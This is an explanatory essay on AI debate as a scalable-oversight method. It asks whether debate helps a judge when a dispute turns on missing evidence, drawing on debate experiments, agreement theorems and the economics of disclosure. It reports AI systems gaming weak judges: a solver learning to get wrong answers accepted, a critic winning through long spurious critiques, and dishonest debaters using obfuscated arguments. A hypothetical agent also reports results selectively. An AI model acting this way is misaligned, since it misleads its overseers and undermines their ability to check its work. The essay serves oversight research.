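# Does debate between AI systems help a judge when the dispute turns on missing facts?

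## How debate is meant to help, and what a judge can lack

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides between them. The judge can be a person or an AI model weaker than the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate at OpenAI, in *AI safety via debate*, as a way to train systems whose answers people can no longer check for themselves. It is one approach to scalable oversight, which Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skills and time.

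In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and training rewards whatever scores well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when those people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

A person might fail to tell the difference because the reasoning is too hard to follow, or because they have never seen the facts it rests on, even if the reasoning is easy. Irving and colleagues had mostly the first difficulty in mind, but the experiments that favour debate mostly concern the second. Buhl and colleagues summarised the evidence in 2025 and reported that debate had improved accuracy where the debaters had more information than the judge, but that the improvement had not carried over to set-ups with little or no information gap.

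### The procedure and the claim behind it

Irving and colleagues lay out the simplest version of the game in five steps:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each agent plays to maximise its chance of winning.

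Developers would train the agents by self-play, with copies of one model debating each other many times. After training, they could stop at step 2 and use the answer, since the argument's purpose is to train the model. In most experiments, the experimenter assigns one agent the correct answer (the honest debater) and the other a wrong one (the dishonest debater), instead of letting both choose. If the honest debater beats every dishonest debater, an agent trained to win would do best by being honest.

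The paper's running example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that Bali won't work because the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind. A full list of the considerations for and against every destination would be enormous, but the judge reads only the one line of argument that two strong opponents chose to contest.

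The case for debate rests on the claim by Irving and colleagues that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. If this is right, an agent that expects its lies to be refuted does better to start with the truth. Irving and colleagues hope that at every Nash equilibrium of the game (where neither agent can gain by changing strategy alone), both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They treat the claim about lying as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

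One known way for debate to fail is through an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find with a feasible amount of computation. Buhl and colleagues explain that in the classic form of debate, a debater who cannot identify the flaw in the opponent's argument loses, so a dishonest debater can avoid losing by using obfuscation. Researchers have since designed protocols to make this a losing strategy.

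The holiday example also shows a simpler difficulty that doesn't depend on clever arguments. In his last line, Bob claims that expedited passport service takes two weeks. A judge who doesn't know how long it takes can't check this against anything in the transcript. If Bob made up the figure, Alice can say so, but the judge would then have two conflicting assertions and no way to tell from the transcript which is true.

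### What the complexity result assumes

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program H, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Working alone, H can settle the problems in the class P. If one agent proposes a solution x for H to check, H can also settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify.

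If an opponent then replies with y, the first agent wins if there is some x for which H accepts whatever y the opponent picks, or in symbols ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go is one such problem. So a weak judge could, in principle, supervise answers to questions far beyond its own abilities.

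For example, suppose the question is how many primes lie below 2²⁰, a little over a million. Alice gives a total and a count for the lower half of the range, which together determine the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half-counts is wrong too, and Bob names a half whose count is wrong. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After twenty splits, the dispute is about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Apart from that test, the judge only has to add and subtract.

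The argument depends on that last test. The judge can check whether one number is prime without trusting anyone else's claim, and the theorem requires a judge who can settle the final point this way. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that the judges in their model are "limited but free of error".

The dependence is easier to see in a later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time*, in which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how many bits a judge has to read to decide a debate correctly. In one of their protocols, Alice writes down the value of every gate in a circuit that computes the answer, and Bob points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads only Bob's pointer and three values, which is at most log₂(size of the circuit) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. But some gates take their inputs directly from the data in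 the question, and to check one of those, the judge looks up the data.

Take that access away and the protocol breaks. If the judge has to rely on the debaters' reports of the data, Alice can report a 1 and Bob a 0, and the debate ends with the judge no wiser than before. More reasoning power would not help. Irving and colleagues say as much in a remark about questions too large to show to a judge, which is easy to pass over. They let the agents reveal small parts of the material and add that debate works only if the revealed part "cannot be a lie". Two debaters could argue for ever about how a coin fell if nobody ever uncovers it. (Some later protocols let the judge obtain a measurement or a search result from outside the debate, which is one way of uncovering the coin.)

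### The first experiment: debating with pixels

The experiment in the 2018 paper satisfies this condition by design. It uses MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Two agents see the full image and the judge does not. Each agent declares a digit, one true and one false, and then they take turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge has seen four or six. The judge is a small image classifier that Irving and colleagues trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few inked pixels picked at random. The agent whose digit the judge scores higher wins.

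A search program, not a learned model, played both agents. It chose each move by simulating 10,000 continuations against the actual judge, to approximate the best possible play on both sides. For every image, the program played the honest digit against each of the nine possible lies, and the liar won that image if any of the nine succeeded.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar free to change digit | Honest wins, liar held to one digit |
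|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With six pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time without debate and 88.9% with it, even though an opponent trying to mislead the judge picked half of the pixels in the debate. A good part of the gain comes from holding the liar to one declared digit. Without that rule, the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong digit, and could change the lie to suit the pixels already revealed.

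OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that announced the paper, explains the result with the intuition that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly support the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie. In the post's sample game, the image is a 5. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve to make it look like a 6, and the honest agent responds with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have no ink.

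These agents exchanged no arguments. Apart from declaring a digit, they only revealed pixels, so the whole improvement over random pixels came from which pixels the judge saw. The judge saw each pixel's true value, so the liar could deceive only by choosing which pixels to reveal. Even that was limited, because both agents saw the whole image and the honest agent could reveal anything the liar left out.

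The one exception was that agents could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest agent could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink. The successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, with 5s passed off as 8s and 4s as 9s. Irving and colleagues suspect this rule was the cause.

In the paper's second game, which uses language, two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and talk to a judge who cannot see it. They may lie, but each may also show the judge one actual pixel of the photograph during the game. Suppose Alice claims that a certain spot is green. If Bob knows this is false, he can reveal that pixel and win, so if he doesn't, he effectively concedes the point. One fact that the judge can trust thus limits lying across a long series of unsupported statements. Irving and colleagues report that lying was extremely difficult once people knew how to play, but they base this on informal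 play and give no counts.

Theorists then built the guarantee into their models. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, generalise the digit game to debates in which each argument reveals one elementary feature of the world. They leave out false reports because, they argue, an opponent would point out the lie and the judge could then test the feature and penalise the liar. This is reasonable when the judge can run the test, but it leaves open what happens otherwise. Researchers still use the pixel set-up. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, use MNIST pixels to test a scheme that rewards agents for showing a judge as little as it needs.

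### Consultancy, the usual comparison

The digit experiment compared debate with random pixels, not with a single agent choosing pixels to support one digit, so it does not show what the second debater adds. Later researchers added this comparison, using a baseline that Michael and colleagues named consultancy. The judge hears one AI, the consultant, which argues for one of two answers and takes the judge's questions. The experimenter assigns it the correct answer half the time. Michael and colleagues intend this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a non-expert deals with a single expert who may be misleading them, and nobody else is there to contradict the expert.

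Ordinary consultancy is easy to beat, because a judge who believes every consultant will be right exactly half of the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, acknowledge that it is probably a weak baseline for this reason, and they add two others. In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it would itself have given, so a judge who trusts it does as well as the AI does. In the other baseline, the judge answers alone. A protocol can beat ordinary consultancy comfortably and still be no better than either of these.

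### Knowing more and thinking better

Irving and colleagues wanted to study debaters more capable than their judge, but in 2018 AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks. So they let the debaters see something the judge could not, in their words replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". The literature since has dealt with both kinds of gap, in reasoning ability and in knowledge.

An evidence asymmetry, which many papers call an information asymmetry, exists when the debaters can see relevant evidence that the judge cannot. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the debaters had read a science-fiction story that the judge had not. The judge saw only the debaters' arguments and the short passages they chose to quote. The judge was able to read and understand the story, so access to it and enough time would largely close the gap.

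In a capability asymmetry, all parties see the same evidence, but the debaters reason better or know more than the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions in front of a weaker judge model. The judge saw the problem, the full solution and the critique. Without the critique, the model learned over time to get the judge to accept wrong answers. With it, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length. The judge favoured longer text and accepted spurious critiques even though it had all the information needed to reject them.

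Kenton, Siegel and colleagues regard hiding the text from the judge as an artificial handicap. They expect the lasting differences between people and superhuman AI to include mathematics, logic, creativity and factual knowledge, and a judge who lacks only a document represents few of these. This is a fair criticism of the experiments as tests of debate in general, but judges can also lack evidence outside the laboratory. Irving and colleagues' examples of questions too big to show a judge include ones about a 10-gigapixel picture of the sky and the whole internet.

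Factual knowledge also doesn't fit neatly into either kind of gap. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had a strong model debate little-known scientific and technical developments before non-expert judges, and gave the debaters no privileged source. They class the gap between debaters and judge as a capability asymmetry. One of their questions is whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. A judge who has never heard of the accident lacks a fact that better reasoning can't supply. If the debaters know the fact, they know it from training, so they have no text to quote or pixel to reveal.

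## Telling a dispute over facts from a dispute over reasoning

A dispute is over facts if it would end once everyone saw the same evidence, and over reasoning if it would continue. Anyone running a debate needs to know which kind they have, because more argument may settle a dispute over reasoning but can't supply a missing document or measurement. They often can't tell from the transcript alone, because a disagreement about what an unseen file contains looks much like one about what it implies.

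Four steps help to tell a dispute over facts from a dispute over reasoning: breaking the two arguments into claims, finding the claim on which the disagreement depends, asking each side which observation would change its answer, and then imagining (or running) a version in which both sides share all their information, to see whether they still disagree. No single paper sets out the procedure in this form, but researchers have worked on most of its parts.

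### When the log is missing

Suppose an AI agent tests a new version of a data-processing program against the old one on 200 files but reports results for only 180 of them. The new version handled 162 correctly (90%) and the old version 153 (85%), so the agent concludes that the new version is more accurate. Alice defends this conclusion, and Bob argues that the experiment doesn't support it. The debaters and the judge have the agent's summary but not the log of the run.

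Step 1 is to list the claims that Alice's argument needs, along with the evidence for each and whatever evidence is missing. The counts have to be right, both versions must have had the same files, the gap must be too large to be luck, and leaving out 20 files must not have changed the result. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a standard record of this sort, with fields for the claim, the kind of reasoning it needs, the evidence offered and the evidence missing. Chang and Chang haven't yet tested whether this format improves decisions.

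Step 2 is to find the crux, the narrowest claim that the debaters still dispute and that the verdict depends on. Suppose Bob accepts everything except the claim about the 20 files. If those files were damaged and neither version could open them, the 90% and 85% stand. But if the new version crashed on all 20 while the old one got 17 of them right, the new version scored 162 out of 200 in total (81%) and the old one 170 (85%), so the old version is better.

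*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can predict what its forecasts will disagree about, using 59 basketball games. A small model forecast each game nine times, and the researchers extracted the cruxes, the factual questions that pairs of forecasts answered differently. Before seeing any forecast, the same model also predicted what those questions would be. After grouping questions with the same meaning, the researchers found that only 13.4% of the groups contained both predicted and actual cruxes, compared with 39.2% if the "predicted" and "actual" labels were shuffled at random. For one game, the model predicted a dispute about whether free throws would be decisive, but its forecasts differed on whether a team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier match.

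Reading a single finished forecast worked better, but it still revealed only 28.6% of the cruxes found by comparing all nine. So it is safer to identify the crux from the arguments themselves, and from several debates on the same question if the budget allows. The study counts every crux equally, so some of the missed ones may not have mattered much.

Step 3 is to ask each side which observation would change its answer. Alice says she would give up if the log showed the new version crashing on the 20 files. Bob says he would give up if it showed that neither version could open them. Both sides name the same log entry, which is a good sign that the dispute is about evidence. The observation has to be specific. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that scores cruxes by how far their resolution moves a prediction market, gives whether the economy will "show signs of weakness"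 as an example of a poor crux for forecasting a recession.

A debater with an assigned side has a reason to answer this question badly, since naming the observation that would refute its case helps the opponent. It is better to ask fresh copies of the models with no assigned side.

Step 4 is full disclosure. In this example nobody can produce the log, so the judge has to imagine it. Either possible entry would end the argument, so this is an evidence dispute. Where the evidence exists, the judge can run the test by giving all of it to the fresh copies and seeing whether they still disagree. If they agree, that doesn't prove them right. Chang and Chang warn that when a model checks its own work, agreement may reflect the model's habits and not the world, and two copies of one model have the same weakness.

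The evidence also has to be exactly the same for both. Reber and colleagues chose basketball because they could gather the scouting reports once and hold them fixed, and the nine forecasts still split on the winner in 29 of the 59 games. Some of that split may have come from differences in what the reports mentioned rather than from reasoning, because each forecast used only one of the three reports on each team.

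The judge can take the same test. If a judge reaches the right answer after seeing all the evidence and no arguments, the judge had been missing evidence. Repeating this comparison over many questions measures how much of debate's benefit comes from evidence and how much from argument.

### When both sides have read the log

Now suppose the log survives and everyone has read it. It shows that the new version hit a 60-second time limit on all 20 missing files, and that the old version finished them and got 17 right. Alice argues that the time limit was part of the test, not the program, so the files the new version never finished are no evidence of its accuracy either way. Bob argues that a program that doesn't finish has failed.

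The two lists of claims now differ only on how to count an unfinished file. This crux is a step of inference, not an event that somebody could look up. Alice says she would concede if the new version had ten minutes per file and still got fewer than eight of the 20 right, because the old version would then be ahead overall. Bob says no further run would change his answer, because users need a result within a minute.

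The disagreement has continued after disclosure, so this is a reasoning dispute. Alice's reply shows that it could partly become an evidence dispute again, since a longer run would produce evidence that nobody has yet. Bob's objection would remain even then, because it concerns what "more accurate" ought to mean. The judge would have to settle that by asking what the comparison was for.

Reasoning disputes in this sense include disagreements about standards and values, where neither side has made a mistake. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) sorts disagreements between AI agents by whether their reasoning matched and whether their conclusions matched. According to the paper, agents that reasoned alike but reached different conclusions were probably disagreeing about norms. Human annotators disagreed slightly more about these cases than about cases where the agents differed in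 both reasoning and conclusions (0.78 against 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1).

### What the agreement theorem implies

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) gives the classic explanation of why seeing the same evidence should end a disagreement. In Aumann's setup, two people start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either has seen any evidence. They then receive different information about some event, and each works out a posterior, the probability of the event given that information. Aumann proves that if the posteriors are common knowledge, they must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know both posteriors, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end.

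In the proof, each person's information divides the possible states of the world into cells, and the person knows only which cell the true state is in. If the posteriors are common knowledge, there is a set of states P made up of whole cells of the first person. The event has probability q₁ in each of those cells, so its probability across P is also q₁. But P is also made up of whole cells of the second person, so by the same argument the event's probability across P is q₂. Hence q₁ = q₂.

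Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where two people start out thinking every bias equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If instead each makes four tosses, and one sees three heads while the other sees one, their estimates are again 2/3 and 1/3. Someone who doesn't know how many tosses the other made can't tell from the estimate how much evidence it is based on, and agreement takes more rounds of exchange.

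*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows that if two people share a prior and each has only finitely many possible pieces of information, they will come to agree by repeatedly telling each other their current posteriors and revising. They can look stubborn for a long time before that, since for any number n there is an example in which both repeat the same conflicting posteriors for n − 1 rounds and then suddenly agree. The posterior they agree on can differ from the one they would have reached by sharing the evidence directly, though such cases are rare in this model.

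When people exchange only their answers, it is not rare for them to agree on an answer that their pooled evidence would reverse. In a model from *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026), Alice may have a piece of evidence that puts "yes" at 70%. Bob's evidence lowers that to 55%, so he also says "yes", and Alice learns nothing from his answer. Alice has a second piece of evidence that is useless without Bob's, and all three pieces together would put "yes" at 45%. With the weights in this example, pooling the evidence would reverse the shared answer a quarter of the time. Exchanging exact probabilities fixes the problem in the model. But when Shi and colleagues had real language models state probabilities in a maze task, the raw figures were often no more useful than bare answers until the researchers corrected the figures for bias. Full disclosure in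 step 4 therefore has to mean disclosing the evidence, not just each side's opinion.

Under the assumptions of these results, two people who still disagree haven't finished exchanging information. If they have seen all the same evidence and disagree anyway, an assumption has failed: they had different priors, one of them reasoned badly, or one is not reporting an honest opinion. The theorem doesn't cover disputes over reasoning because it assumes that both people reason correctly. Aumann discusses bad reasoning, remarking that people who respect each other may still "ascribe to each other errors in calculating posteriors".

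A judge learns nothing from the fact that assigned debaters disagree, because the experimenter picked their answers and each debater would defend its answer whatever the evidence. Cowen and Hanson, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2015), call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows", but an assigned answer doesn't summarise what the debater knows. A proof in *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) uses the same fact, that a speaker who would announce the same figure in every possible situation reveals nothing by announcing it. Assigned debaters can therefore disagree for ever without either being irrational, and the judge can learn only from what they produce and what they fail to answer.

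*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) classifies debate as a process in which two agents must agree exactly and aren't assumed to share a prior. That might describe agents who are free to choose and revise their answers, but it doesn't describe the usual debate experiment.

*Rational Dialogues* also shows that a judge can't tell poor reasoning from hidden evidence by looking only at the probabilities each side states. Its main theorem is that almost any finite sequence of stated probabilities could be the opening of a perfectly rational exchange between two people with private evidence. For example, both could say 1/4 twice and then both jump to 3/4. The only exception is an exchange in which one person claims certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree. Debate transcripts contain reasons as well as probabilities, so the first three steps work on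 claims.

### Who has the evidence

What to do about an evidence dispute depends on who has the evidence that bears on the crux. There are five cases, including one where the judge already has everything:

| Who has the evidence | The experiment example | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Both debaters, but not the judge | Alice and Bob have the log, and the judge has the summary | An extract from the log that the judge can trust |
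| One debater | Only Bob has the log | Disclosure by Bob, and some check that the log is genuine |
| Nobody | The agent never saved the log | A new run or another measurement |
| Everyone, but the judge can't follow the inference | The judge has the log but can't see why leaving out crashed files biases the comparison | An explanation in steps small enough to check |
| A mixture | The log runs to millions of lines | An extract, and an argument that it is representative |

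The hidden-story experiment by Michael and colleagues belongs in the top row because either debater could object if the other misdescribed the story. If only Bob has the log, Alice can call his account implausible, but she can't point to the line that refutes it. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the judge had all the evidence but couldn't always follow the inference.

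Many disputes are probably over both facts and reasoning. Shi and colleagues give the example of coding agents that inspect different files because the whole repository won't fit in any one model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. A judge with access to such a repository can look up any of the evidence but will read only a small part of it. The part it reads determines which facts it has, and the debaters can argue about whether that part is typical. Handing over everything may not help either, since the recipient may be unable to work out the right answer from it.

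A dispute is also a mixture when a debater has knowledge it can't quote, as in the question about the supersonic accident. Suppose Bob knows from training that the new version relies on a library that crashes on very large files. Step 4 is impossible here because Bob can't disclose the source of his knowledge. The nearest substitute is to look for a document that records the fault, or to run the library on a large file.

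### Letting the models resolve the dispute

If the crux matters so much, perhaps the models should look for it together instead of trying to win. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, built a protocol on this idea. They adapted it from double crux, a technique for conversations between people in which both sides look for a claim that would change either one's mind. (Sabien, in *Double Crux*, names Aumann's theorem among the ideas behind the technique.)

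Two models first answer a multiple-choice question separately. If their answers differ, each reads the other's reasoning, lists every concrete conflict, and notes which side has the stronger argument on each. Each model then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and restates its reasoning. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model judges the final positions. In the comparison debates, each model has to defend its first answer to the end.

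Jiang and colleagues paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B were the judges. The questions came from GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) and the text-only multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers kept the 620 questions on which the two models disagreed and one was right.

| Method | Average accuracy |
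|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Judge reads each model's separate case, with no exchange | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |
| The more accurate model of each pair, with no judge | 64.6% |

Collaborative resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of model pair, dataset and judge, and in eight of those the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. It didn't beat the policy of always believing the better model. Jiang and colleagues checked whether the protocol was merely passing on that model's answers by repeating the comparison on questions where each model was right about half the time. Resolution won 11 of the 12 combinations on these questions, with an average accuracy of about 59%, so the discussions did move slightly towards the truth.

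The judge contributed little to the result. The models agreed on at least 96% of questions, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. The judge almost always accepted their answer even when both were wrong. Resolution by the GPT-4o and Claude pair beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest of three judges, but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger judges.

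Jiang and colleagues attribute the successes to good calibration, meaning that the models' stated confidence matched how often they were right, but their numbers don't support this very well. The calibration error was about 0.10 when a model chose the right answer and about 0.50 when it chose the wrong one. Under their scoring, a model would get these figures if it reported high confidence four times in five and medium confidence otherwise, whether it was right or wrong, so a listener could learn very little from its confidence.

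The protocol also assumes that both models are honestly looking for the answer. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest model would be as much of a problem here as in debate. They tested the protocol only on already trained models, not as a training method, and the judge couldn't ask questions.

The gains probably come mostly from reasoning disputes, since everyone saw the full question and nobody had a private document. One of the paper's examples asks for an intermediate result in making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7. Claude answered 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24, and GPT-4o answered 6 without finding a calculation that worked. Anyone can check these answers with arithmetic. Another example asks which of four molecular structures plays no part in a treatment that makes cells skip a faulty section of a gene. A judge who doesn't know which structures form during that process is missing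 a fact that the models can supply only from memory.

Jiang and colleagues don't report how many conflicts were of each kind. But their prompt makes the models list every conflict, so someone could apply step 4 to the lists by giving both models a textbook passage on each disputed point and counting how many conflicts disappear.

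## When opposed parties can be expected to bring the facts out

If the debaters have a document and the judge doesn't, the judge has to hope that one of them will produce it. Economists have studied this situation since about 1980, with salesmen, lawyers and company managers in place of AI systems, and have worked out fairly exactly when that hope is reasonable. Someone who would gain from revealing the evidence must have it, the judge must be able to verify it, showing it must take little effort or expense, and the judge must draw the right conclusion when nobody shows anything.

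### Talk and evidence

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, model an adviser who knows something and can only talk about it. The adviser and the listener want somewhat different things, and the adviser can lie. In equilibrium, the adviser gives only coarse information, in effect reporting only which of a set of intervals contains the true value of the unknown quantity.

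For example, suppose the quantity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the adviser wants the listener's estimate to be 10 too high. The adviser can credibly convey only whether the value is above or below 30, because the adviser would exaggerate if the listener believed more precise reports. The listener then estimates 65 or 15. An adviser who knows that the value is exactly 30 would like an estimate of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so advisers who know of a higher or lower value have no reason to lie about which side of 30 it is on.

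An assigned debater is a much worse adviser than this. It would make a persuasive but unsupported claim whether or not the claim was true, so the judge learns nothing from the claim beyond which answer the debater was assigned. Bob's claim about two-week passports is an example.

When a party argues with evidence, what it can show depends on what is true. Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, gives the example of playing the piano. Someone who can play can prove it by playing, but someone who can't play has no way to prove that, because a pianist could also refuse to play. Similarly, a debater can show the line in a log to prove that the log records a crash, but can't prove that it isn't holding back a second log.

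According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most of the theory deals either with talk that nobody can check or with evidence that people can withhold but not falsify. Some arguments, such as proofs, are like that evidence, because a judge who can check every step doesn't need to trust whoever wrote them.

### Why one informed party may reveal everything

Suppose a product is equally likely to be grade 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The seller knows the grade and can either show a genuine certificate or say nothing. The buyer pays a price in pounds equal to the grade they expect on average.

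1. If every seller kept quiet, the buyer would pay £3, the average. Sellers with grades 4 and 5 can get more by showing their certificates, so they do.
2. Silence now means grade 1, 2 or 3, and the buyer pays £2 for it. The seller with grade 3 shows the certificate.
3. Silence now means grade 1 or 2, and the buyer pays £1.50. The seller with grade 2 shows the certificate.
4. Only grade 1 is left, and the buyer pays £1 for silence.

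The buyer learns the grade in every case, even though the seller is the only source and sellers with grades 1 and 2 would have earned more if the buyer hadn't known it. Economists call this unraveling.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the result for a salesman with any number of pieces of data about a product. The salesman could always disclose everything, so whatever he chooses to say must leave the buyer with an estimate of the product's quality at least as high as full disclosure would. But if the buyer understands the salesman's strategy, her estimate, averaged over all the data he might have, equals the true average quality, as it would under full disclosure. Since her estimate is never lower than it would be under full disclosure, and is the same on average, it can never be higher. So the buyer learns everything that matters for the purchase from the salesman's report.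 Milgrom notes that Sanford Grossman had already given essentially the same argument.

Milgrom points out that the proof relies on the strong assumption that the buyer can verify both the data and statements like "I have reported everything I know." A judge in a debate can rarely verify that a debater has reported everything it knows.

A debate also differs from this sale because the buyer pays more as the estimated grade rises, while a judge usually picks one of two answers. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, explain that when the only choice is whether to buy, sellers of good products may not mind being mixed up with sellers of worse ones, as long as the buyer buys. Suppose the price in the example is fixed at £2.50. The average grade is 3, so the buyer is willing to buy from a silent seller, and even a seller with grade 5 gains nothing by showing a certificate.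 Two buyers in five then get a product worth less than they paid. Lipman shows that full disclosure is also an equilibrium in this kind of game if the buyer refuses to buy without proof, but the theory doesn't guarantee that people will settle on that equilibrium.

### What an opponent adds

An opponent who had the same certificates and wanted the sale to fail would fix this by showing the certificate whenever the grade was 1 or 2. The buyer would then never buy by mistake, even without drawing any conclusion from the seller's silence. If a judge is about to give the wrong verdict and some evidence would correct it, one of two opposed parties gains by producing that evidence.

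In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examine the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They find that competition may not be necessary if the judge is strategically sophisticated and well informed. If the judge is unsophisticated or badly informed, competition is not generally enough. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the judge's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication.

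The idea that opposed parties will bring out the facts is probably the best theoretical argument for using debate in evidence disputes, since two debaters who can each win only if the other loses are as opposed as two parties can be. But they are opposed only about the verdict. If the experimenter has offered two wrong answers, neither debater has a reason to produce a document that supports a third answer, unless it hurts the opponent's case more than their own.

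*Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) shows that surprisingly little has to be provable for a judge to reach the right conclusion when the judge knows that the speakers have conflicting preferences, because one of them will want to correct any mistaken inference. In his lectures, Lipman illustrates this with two lawyers arguing over damages. Lawyer 1 wants a large award and has no evidence. Lawyer 2 wants a small award and can prove only that the damages are not equal to some particular figure. Lawyer 1 names a figure, and lawyer 2 then presents evidence and names another. The judge accepts lawyer 2's figure if the evidence refutes lawyer 1's, and otherwise accepts lawyer 1's.

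If lawyer 1 exaggerates, lawyer 2 refutes the figure and names a tiny one, but lawyer 2 cannot refute a true figure. So lawyer 1 tells the truth, and the judge gets the right figure without knowing what either lawyer wants or what range of damages is plausible. Lipman notes that the result fails if both lawyers speak at once.

This is close to Irving and colleagues' claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, and it shows how much that claim depends on access to the evidence. Suppose the true damages are £100,000 and lawyer 2 has the evidence only with probability q. If lawyer 1 claims £1 million, and a refutation would reduce the award to nothing, the claim is worth £1 million × (1 − q) on average. Lying therefore pays more than telling the truth unless q is at least 0.9. In a debate between two fixed answers, a liar can't increase the payoff by exaggerating.

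Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) find in *Competition in Persuasion* that more competition can bring out either more information or less. Their senders start out knowing no more than anyone else and choose what information to produce. The paper identifies the condition under which competing senders never reveal less than colluding ones would, whatever their preferences. Roughly, whatever the others produce, each sender must be able to bring about any more informative outcome alone. Two debaters who have each read a different half of a log don't meet this condition, because neither can reveal the whole log alone.

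*Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021) compared one sender with two in the laboratory. Two senders together revealed more information than one, though not all of it, and the receiver earned more.

### Reading an opponent's silence

Unraveling relies on the buyer knowing that the seller has a certificate. Dye published a model in 1985 that Lipman describes as a workhorse of economics, finance and accounting. In it, the seller has perfect evidence only with some probability, and the buyer can't tell a seller who has no evidence from one who is hiding it.

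Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth anything from £0 to £60, and three sellers in four have a test report that proves its value. In equilibrium, sellers show any report above £20 and hide the rest. A quarter of all sellers are silent because they have no report, and their products are worth £30 on average. Another quarter are silent because their report is below £20, and their products are worth £10 on average. The buyer therefore pays the average of the two groups, £20, for a product without a report, so sellers with reports below £20 gain nothing by showing them. Unraveling stops there, and the worst third of the reports stay hidden.

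An opponent's silence can be informative in the same way. Suppose a judge gives claim H a probability of 0.5. If H is false, a damning document exists that proves it false, and if H is true there is no such document. Whenever the document exists, the opponent of H holds it with probability q, and an opponent who holds it shows it. If H is true, the opponent is always silent. If H is false, the opponent is silent with probability 1 − q. So, by Bayes' rule, the probability of H after silence is

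0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − q)) = 1 / (2 − q).

If q is 0.9, silence raises the judge's belief in H from 0.5 to 0.91. If q is 0.2, silence raises it only to 0.56. If the only speaker argues for H, as in a consultancy, silence leaves the belief at 0.5, because that speaker would never show the document. Adding a second debater helps here only if that debater is likely to have the document.

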